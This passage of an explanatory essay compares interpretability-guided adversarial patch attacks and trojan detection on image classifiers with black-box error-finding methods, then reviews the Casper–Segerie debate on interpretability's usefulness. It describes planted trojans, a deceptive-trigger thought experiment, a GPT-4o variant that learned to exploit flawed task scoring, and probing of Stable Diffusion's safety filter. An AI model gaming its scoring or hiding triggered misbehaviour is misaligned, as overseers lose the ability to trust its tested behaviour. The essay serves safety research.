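| Search for one pair of classes | Passes with gradients | Passes without | Cost in forward passes |
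|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE with 30 synthetic patches | 61,440 | 15,000 | 137,880 |
| SNAFUE with 4 synthetic patches | 8,192 | 15,000 | 31,384 |
| Every natural image on 50 photographs | 0 | 13,272,850 | 13,272,850 |
| Every natural image on one photograph, the best 5,000 on ten, the best 300 on 50 | 0 | 330,457 | 330,457 |

SNAFUE takes about a hundredth as much computation as the full brute-force search. Using four synthetic patches instead of 30 reduces this further and worked about as well. But the full search is a poor baseline because it tests even unpromising images 50 times. The staged search drops such images early and takes only 2.4 times as much computation as SNAFUE with its default settings. It might discard a good image because of one unlucky photograph, but it doesn't need gradients, a generator or access to the network's activations.

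Even that advantage is uncertain, because the count includes only passes through the attacked network. Each training step also runs the generator and an auxiliary classifier. If each uses as much compute as the attacked ResNet18, training compute triples and SNAFUE's total rises to about 384,000, more than the staged search's total. The count also omits the tests used to pick the best ten of the 30 synthetic patches, any failed runs, and the earlier training of the generator and the auxiliary classifier.

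By the same arithmetic, the missing random-image control could use the compute of one default SNAFUE search to paste each of about 2,750 random images into all 50 photographs and keep the best ten. Training the synthetic patches is worthwhile only if the 300 candidates chosen with their help yield better attacks than those random images.

According to the table, the large experiment used around 716,000 forward passes for each of the 963 pairs in which a patch succeeded at least half the time. Somebody also has to interpret the results. If each set of ten pictures takes a minute, the 5,000 sets would take 83 hours, so for a search of this size human time may still be a greater burden than computation.

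### Grouping the errors a network already makes

The simplest test from outside is to run the classifier on labelled photographs and look at its mistakes. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, and a ResNet-50 that gets 76% of them right makes about 12,000 errors. That is too many to study one at a time, so several research teams have written programs that group similar errors.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, call such a group a slice. An example is chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain. Some classifiers miss these cases because they have learned to look for the drain used in treatment. Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, and works in three steps:

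1. Turn every image into a vector with CLIP or a similar image-and-text model.
2. Sort the images into groups that have similar vectors, the same true label and the same prediction.
3. Average the vectors in each group, subtract the average for the class, and find the phrase whose CLIP vector is closest to the result.

For the second step, the program fits a statistical model in which an image's likelihood is

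$$\sum_j P(j)\,P(z \mid j)\,\big[P(y \mid j)\,P(\hat{y} \mid j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $j$ runs over the groups, $z$ is the image's vector, $y$ its true label and $\hat{y}$ the classifier's prediction. A small $\gamma$ produces groups that look alike, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. A large $\gamma$ produces groups that share a mistake, even if the images have little else in common.

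Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew the answer, because they had made one subclass rare, tied the label to an irrelevant feature, or mislabelled part of the data. The cases covered photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For about 35% of the slices, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first among thousands of candidate phrases.

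In one comparison, they replaced CLIP's vectors with the final-layer activations of the classifier under test, which are close to what SNAFUE uses for matching. On photographs, the share of correct images among the top ten in a slice fell by nearly 15 points, so the classifier's own activations were less useful for finding its errors than those of an unrelated model. A general-purpose model trained only on images did as well as CLIP, so CLIP's language training doesn't explain the difference.

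This is weaker evidence against SNAFUE than it seems, because the gap was much smaller for the slices that most resemble copy/paste attacks, those in which the classifier relied on an irrelevant feature. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that a classifier which relies on a feature must represent it somewhere. On the same slices, a crude baseline that sorted images only by true label and predicted label beat Domino's statistical model. A tester who suspects this kind of error might do well to start by looking through one such group, such as all the whales that the network misclassifies as sharks.

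In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues also repair the errors. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP vectors to predict whether the original network will be right or wrong. The classifier gives a direction in CLIP's space that runs from easy images to hard ones. To describe this direction, they take the vector for a specific caption, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", subtract the vector for a general one, such as "a photo of a person", and check how closely the difference aligns with the direction.

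They first tried this on a network that classified faces as old or young, trained on data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed most of the training images of one subclass from each of 20 categories, for example beavers from "aquatic mammals". That subclass came first among the captions for hard images in 80% of the categories, and first or second in 95%. When they used the method to choose extra training images, accuracy on the neglected subclasses rose more than when they chose images at random, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

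Jain and colleagues also found that the method worked less well with the tested network's own activations. They suggest that a network can memorize its few training photographs of old women and then represent new ones quite differently. SNAFUE could have the same problem when it uses penultimate-layer activations to match natural images to patches.

These methods take little compute. Processing all of ImageNet's validation set takes 50,000 passes through the classifier and 50,000 through CLIP, plus the sorting. But they depend on labelled photographs, and they can find only mistakes that the network makes on those photographs. Casper and colleagues make this objection to searching a test set, which can't reveal what happens when unfamiliar things appear together. For example, ordinary whale photographs can't show how the network responds when a baseball is added. This is a serious limitation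 for someone worried about deliberate attacks, but less so for someone who wants to know which mistakes the network will make on ordinary photographs.

### Generating the test images

A text-to-image model can supply images that the test set lacks. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal used one to test classifiers as black boxes in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. They searched for descriptions that cause a particular error more often than a plain prompt does. For a ResNet-50, they picked three classes at random and chose a wrong label for each by hand. Their program then found the descriptions in the table.

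| Class and error | Description found | Error rate, plain prompt | Error rate with description | Images generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat → snow leopard | Green background | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 9.1 million, then 625,000 |
| Fly → bee | On a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 1.4 million, then 2,800 |
| Crayfish → chainlink fence | In a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 4.3 million, then 1,200 |

The flower makes the error almost 500 times as common, but the error still appears in fewer than one image in a hundred. The searches needed so much computation because the program kept generating images until it had 20 examples of the chosen error. If each image took one second, the three searches would take one machine about six months. A tester who accepts any serious error, not just one chosen in advance, needs far fewer images. The plain prompt for flies produced a serious error in 0.48% of images,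 so finding 20 would take about 4,200 images.

Because the images are synthetic, the errors might have come from quirks of the generator, so Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish tests with two other generators and with photographs from Google Image Search. With DALL-E 2, the number of flies labelled "bee" rose from 0 to 9 out of 30 when the prompt mentioned a flower. With real photographs, it rose only from 0 to 2 out of 30. If flowers made no difference, both of those errors would fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time. In the crayfish photographs, nets raised the number labelled "chainlink fence" from 0 to 4 out of 30, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The results from real photographs are in the expected direction, but there are too few photographs to be conclusive.

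In a larger run, the program collected 12,332 generated images that fooled the ResNet-50. Of these, 78% also fooled a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and between 39% and 53% fooled networks pretrained on a much larger dataset. A tester could therefore find many of these errors on one network and check for them on another.

The search can also miss an obvious description that causes more errors. The model labeled 0.016% of images of Persian cats in snow as "snow leopard", five times the rate for the description the search had found, which placed the cats on a green background. Error rates among generated images are a poor estimate of error rates in use. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 in nature.

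Wiles and colleagues argue that their results are easier to understand than those of feature-level attacks because they are sentences. "A fly on a flower" needs less interpretation than a patch of coloured balls, and in the trojan survey, fewer than half of the answers for feature-level patches were right. But the sentences mostly describe scenes that a person might have guessed. The traffic light that makes a model mistake a bee for a fly is a stranger error, and a program that generates plausible photographs of bees would rarely include a traffic light.

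More recent methods also work from the network's outputs, including two from 2025: the self-checking agent by Li's group and the search for misleading logos and text by Qraitem's group. That search tried 87,000 items on ten images from each of the other classes. In a two-class task, this takes 870,000 passes per target, several times the computation of a default SNAFUE search, but requires no access to the weights. Both methods need less access to the network and much less of the tester's time than the atlas work, and they rely more on computation.

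### The missing comparison

None of these studies runs an inside method and an outside method on the same network with the same resources. The trojan survey comes closest. It applied nine tools to one ResNet50, but it fixed only the number of images, not the computation or labour. It also didn't include a slice-finding program or a group of testers who worked from the network's errors alone.

Such a group might have done surprisingly well on some of the trojans. To plant the link between forks and cicadas, the researchers relabelled about one training photograph in 1,500. If forks are at least that common in the validation set, it contains 33 or more photographs with forks. The trojan works about 31% of the time, so the model should label about ten of them "cicada". An ordinary ResNet-50 wrongly assigns the average class to about 12 photographs in the whole validation set. A tester who looked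 through all the photographs wrongly labelled "cicada" would see roughly ten with forks among twenty-odd, without optimizing anything. The tester would learn nothing about the smiley emoji trojan, because no ordinary photograph contains that patch.

A fair trial would give each team the same network, number of passes and working hours, then count the errors that each team described accurately enough for someone else to reproduce on new photographs. It should include flaws like the forks, which favour testing from outside, and flaws like the emoji, which favour synthesis.

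### What real attackers do

Casper's and Carter's groups had access to the internals of the networks they attacked. Most real attackers don't, and there is little sign that they try to use optimization to work around this. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviews the gap between research on attacks and security practice, and reports abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real-world attacker who had computed gradients to build an attack, according to the summary of their work in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

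*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intruders. According to that paper, outsiders have neither the gradients of a deployed detector nor a way to query it, and the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model. A public image classifier, however, may be much easier to query. A successful attack can also go unnoticed, so the absence of known cases doesn't prove that nobody computes gradients. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model by itself, while in practice it is part of a larger system. That system might crop or resize a picture, or have a person check it, before the label has any consequence.

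An attacker without access to the model wouldn't be using gradient search anyway, so it matters little to them whether another attack takes less work. They would instead use trial and error, like the people who pasted smaller pictures into pornographic images to get past filters. An atlas or SNAFUE could still help such an attacker indirectly, because anyone can paste in a baseball once a researcher with access has published the idea. Whether it works then depends on whether the target shares the flaw, as different ImageNet classifiers sometimes seem to do.

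## Did these attacks answer the charge that interpretability had produced few useful tools?

Stephen Casper, who helped build these attacks, also complained that interpretability research was producing few useful tools. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), the first of twelve posts, he wrote that the research "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way." He admitted that he had worded this to provoke. His more careful claim was that a wide gap separated the research from engineering applications, despite the many people working on it. He pointed to a dataset of 5,199 interpretability papers and to a 2022 survey of more than 300 of them he had written with Räuker and others.

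Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that interpretability was a poor way to reduce the risks from advanced AI and might even increase them. By then the atlas patches, feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE were all public, so whether they answer the charge depends on what each critic would have accepted as a useful tool.

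### What the critics counted as useful

Casper judges a tool as an engineer would, by whether it helps someone find or fix flaws that a test set would miss. In the eleventh post, he names three ways a tool can show that it might have engineering value. It can predict how a network will handle interesting inputs, guide edits to the network's behavior, or let someone replace the network with a simpler program recovered from it. He puts designing adversaries and detecting trojans in the first group. He also wants tools to require few resources and be easy to automate.

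A copy/paste attack passes the first of these tests because a description such as "cats make this network label envelopes as cartons" predicts how the network will respond to new images.

Segerie was responding to interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways the field might make AI safer. He wanted to know whether interpretability would reduce the risks from models like GPT, above all the risk that a model deceives its developers. He said he was not criticizing work on small models. He also asked whether the same people could do more good elsewhere. At ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability, and he thought this was far too many.

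An attack on a ResNet can therefore meet Casper's standard but be almost irrelevant to Segerie's, which requires evidence that looking inside a network works better than the alternatives. Researchers have not made that comparison even for image classifiers.

### Who used the attacks as evidence?

Few people besides Casper seem to have done so, and he used his own attacks to support the charge against mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. Elsewhere in his sequence, he asks readers to imagine hearing that researchers in this branch had achieved six impressive things by studying circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons. Two of the six are finding hundreds of interpretable copy/paste attacks and rediscovering trojans. Other researchers had already done all six by other means, so Casper was citing the attacks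 as examples of what the mechanistic branch had failed to deliver.

Segerie reviews five papers from Casper's list of impressive work, including the one on SNAFUE. On whether the method could help find a trigger for deceptive behaviour, he writes, "Conceptually yes, but this is so brittle." The search will miss the trigger if the image generator can't produce it or if it doesn't occur among natural images. He tentatively groups SNAFUE with relaxed adversarial training, which trains a network to behave well even when someone disturbs its internal activations. Relaxed adversarial training was the only long-term use of interpretability that he was somewhat excited about.

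He also used some of the related research against the field. In a footnote he cites the trojan benchmark as a sign that feature visualization isn't useful. The benchmark only half supports this, because one way of drawing the images did no better than guessing while another did three times as well. He also lists the neuron descriptions of Mu and Andreas and of Hernandez's group among works that have not changed how people make vision systems more robust in practice, without discussing the attacks that both groups built from their descriptions.

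Segerie conceded one point in the attacks' favour, that interpretability tools might belong in a red-teaming toolbox because they could lead testers to problems that test sets and ordinary adversarial attacks miss. Carter and colleagues had made much the same claim for their atlas, but their patches are not among Casper's six examples or the five papers Segerie discusses.

People who defended interpretability in the replies to Segerie's post mostly cited work on language models and similar networks. One example was the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Another was a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, which apparently learned to represent the board.

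### How could Casper build the attacks and still press the charge?

Casper discussed the sequence with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He said the field was not "actively and reliably producing tools" for finding and fixing problems, and that good proofs of concept existed but were the exception. On this view, his own attacks were among the exceptions, so their success is compatible with his complaint about the field in general.

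Casper had also listed 21 or 22 papers that seemed to do something an engineer should care about. Most were by people who were not typical members of the AI safety interpretability community. Even if all of them were in the dataset of 5,199 papers, they would make up about 0.4% of it. Casper calls the list subjective and incomplete, so this percentage is better evidence of how rare he thought such work was than of how rare it is.

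He also regards attacks as a form of interpretability. He told Filan that a person who understands a network well enough to exploit it has understood it very well, and that a successful attack reveals something meaningful about the network. Filan offered an example from Go. Researchers had trained a program to beat the best Go programs, although a person could learn to beat this new program after a day or two of lessons. A decent human player could watch how it won and use the same strategy against the best programs. Filan took this as a good sign that people had understood a weakness in those programs. The traffic light on the bee photograph is similar because a person can describe the trick and try it with a new picture.

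Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, commented on Casper's first post that he found this use of "interpretability" confusing. Casper seemed to define the term so broadly that Greenblatt couldn't tell what it left out.

What the attacks can prove depends on how interpretability is defined. If it covers any method that helps people predict or describe a model's behaviour, then SNAFUE counts, but so do programs that only sort a classifier's errors into groups. A success under that definition doesn't show that looking inside the network helped. If interpretability means working out how a network computes its answers, the BigGAN patches hardly qualify, because the optimizer needs the network's gradients but nobody has to know what any neuron does. The atlas patches and the attacks based on neuron descriptions fit this narrower definition best, because a person studied internal features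 first and then chose an object, but they have also had the least systematic testing.

Casper told Filan that adversarial patches had become easier to interpret since 2017, and he credited better image generators and research on adversarial attacks rather than reverse engineering.

### How strong is the evidence?

In the sequence, Casper criticises mechanistic interpretability for cherry-picking examples, studying toy problems, depending on large amounts of expert labour and achieving little of practical use. These criticisms are also a fair standard for judging the attacks.

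The attacks designed by hand share at least two of these faults. A person had to find each one, and the 2021 paper showed the six best photographs out of 50 for each attack. Casper admits that he too has opened papers with the most flattering examples. SNAFUE does better because a fixed rule chose its 5,000 pairs of classes and a program searched for the attacks. It also found real errors in a network that nobody had built to contain them. That is a substantial advantage over a demonstration on a toy problem, although the network, a ResNet18, was already old and small in 2022.

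The trojan benchmark gave the field a public test with known answers, which Casper considers one of its most neglected needs. However, the choice of test partly favours the tools, because a good score shows that a tool can do a job researchers already had in mind for it. When Filan asked why the researchers had used trojans and not, for example, predictions of whether a language model could solve mathematical problems, Casper cited the known answers, convenience and a resemblance to the debugging problems on which existing research had focused.

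Filan also wondered why anyone would expect these tools to find a trojan. If 1% of the training images labelled "dog" showed his face, the picture that best produces the label "dog" would probably still be a dog. Casper, who proposed the method, accepted much of this. He said the better tools usually rely on a generator that has learned from ordinary pictures, which makes their output clearer but less likely to include anything unusual. Such a generator might not be much better at finding a strange trigger than the pictures it learned from. This limitation is close to Segerie's complaint about brittleness.

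An example that Casper attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano shows how serious the limitation could be. In it, a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large to factor with known methods. A program searching for inputs that trigger bad behaviour would have to produce those factors by luck. Casper thinks only two approaches might deal with such a case. Mechanistic interpretability might find the part of the model that checks for the factors. Latent adversarial training, a form of the relaxed training that interested Segerie, might set off the bad behaviour by disturbing the model's activations directly. Searching for patches is neither of these, so the two critics largely agreed that the attacks were not enough for the risk that worried Segerie most.

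In the interview, Casper regarded the benchmark survey scores as a probable minimum, because the participants knew nothing about how the pictures were made. He agreed with Filan that experienced users would probably do better. With the fork trojan, for example, one tool drew something like a heap of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and the participants answered "bowl." Casper thought he would have noticed that the stripes looked like the tines of a fork. But when he informally quizzed Filan and some colleagues, they typically got about two in four right, and Borowski's group had found no significant benefit from expertise in a related task.

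The largest gap is that none of the papers on these attacks reports a repair to a deployed system. Segerie complained that he had never seen anyone in industry use Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method. A commenter who had worked at a computer vision startup disagreed, saying that people there commonly visualized models and adjusted their settings by hand. That is some evidence of everyday use, but of visualization in general rather than these attacks.

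Casper wanted researchers to test their tools on real systems next. He pointed to a 2022 paper by Rando and others on Stable Diffusion's safety filter as an example to follow. The filter turns each generated image into a list of numbers and blocks the image if that list is too close to the list for any forbidden concept. They probed the filter, found problems and reported them. Segerie also praised the paper, but he classed it as adversarial robustness, an example of what people could do instead of interpretability.

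### Replies that did not depend on useful tools

Many defenders of interpretability said a shortage of tools was a poor reason to doubt the research. Greenblatt gave three possible explanations for the shortage. Researchers might have a well-argued plan that still lacked some components, they might be following a rough intuition that the work would eventually help, or they might be doing it because it was interesting or paid their salary. He was not worried about the first. He thought the second was very common and could lead people to spend their effort badly.

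Casper replied that he knew of no written plan of the first kind. Nanda suggested Anthropic researchers' attempt to solve the problem of superposition. He argued that researchers can't properly trace a language model's circuits until someone solves it. An attack on an image classifier has almost no bearing on whether that plan is sound.

The highest-rated reply to Segerie came from Richard Ngo, who objected to judging research by its foreseeable uses. He argued that nobody could have described the applications of electricity before people understood it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy. Segerie answered that this argument would excuse any line of research from scrutiny. Ngo's reply is stronger against the claim that interpretability can never be useful than against Segerie's point about how many researchers should work on it now.

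Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called his team's work mainly a bet on creating new "affordances", meaning abilities that later safety techniques could use. The patches fit this description quite well. With an atlas, Carter's group could guess a failure from a picture, and SNAFUE later automated part of that process.

Another commenter argued that reverse engineering is useful only if researchers can explain most of what a model does, and thought they were very far from that. Methods that study a model at a higher level, in the commenter's view, can be useful with much less. Copy/paste attacks require a person to be right about only one object and one pair of classes, so they are a better argument for these higher-level methods than for reverse engineering.

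### The argument moves to language models

Almost none of the benchmarks Casper mentioned in 2023 involved language, and he said then that he planned to start similar work on language models because they were "here to stay."

In a later review of his own post, Segerie said he was still glad to have written it but acknowledged that some of its claims had become incorrect. He had also come to think the field was more likely to make progress. His main reasons were sparse autoencoders and representation engineering (which looks for directions in a model's activations that people can read or change), not the attacks on image classifiers.

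Readers who returned to the post in 2025 also cited newer work. One described an OpenAI experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. This version and the original both scored 0% on the main test for misaligned behaviour, but a sparse autoencoder showed that a feature associated with a toxic persona was more active in the altered version. The commenter considered this proof that Segerie's pessimism about detecting deception was out of date. Another reader pointed to Anthropic's work on auditing models for hidden objectives, and a third recommended a post titled "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI".

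The OpenAI result is appealing for the same reason as the baseball in the atlas, because looking inside the network suggested a problem that the standard test had missed. But Carter's group could paste in the baseball and watch the label change. A more active feature is only a warning until someone finds an input on which the model misbehaves, so the older attacks still offer clearer proof, though on a much less important system.

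Interpretability researchers remained cautious. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), whose many authors include Nanda and Casper, says that researchers must solve many open problems before the field can deliver many of its scientific and practical benefits. The tools people now discuss include probes and steering, both of which appear in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept, such as the language of a text, from a model's activations. Steering changes the activations to control what the model does.

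Like the atlas patches, these tools often do worse than simpler methods. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 overview, *The Story So Far*, says that attempts to use interpretability for practical tasks such as lie detection generally failed to outperform simpler methods. It adds that researchers have given up hope of a single best technique and that the field is starting to feel exciting again. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reports that experts have been debating more intensely whether the research is worthwhile.

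One response has been to accept Casper's standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should give up on fully reverse-engineering models and measure their progress on tasks relevant to safety. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability then has to compete with methods that don't require the extra effort of looking inside the model. It warns that the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model.

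The atlas patches illustrate this objection, because a test that counted only changed labels would have favoured pixel-level patches and missed the discovery about baseballs and sharks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the opposite position, that engineering advances through concrete results and not through anything as vague as understanding. The trojan survey partly resolves this disagreement, because its scores are concrete results and a tool usually scores well only if it helps people learn something true about the network.
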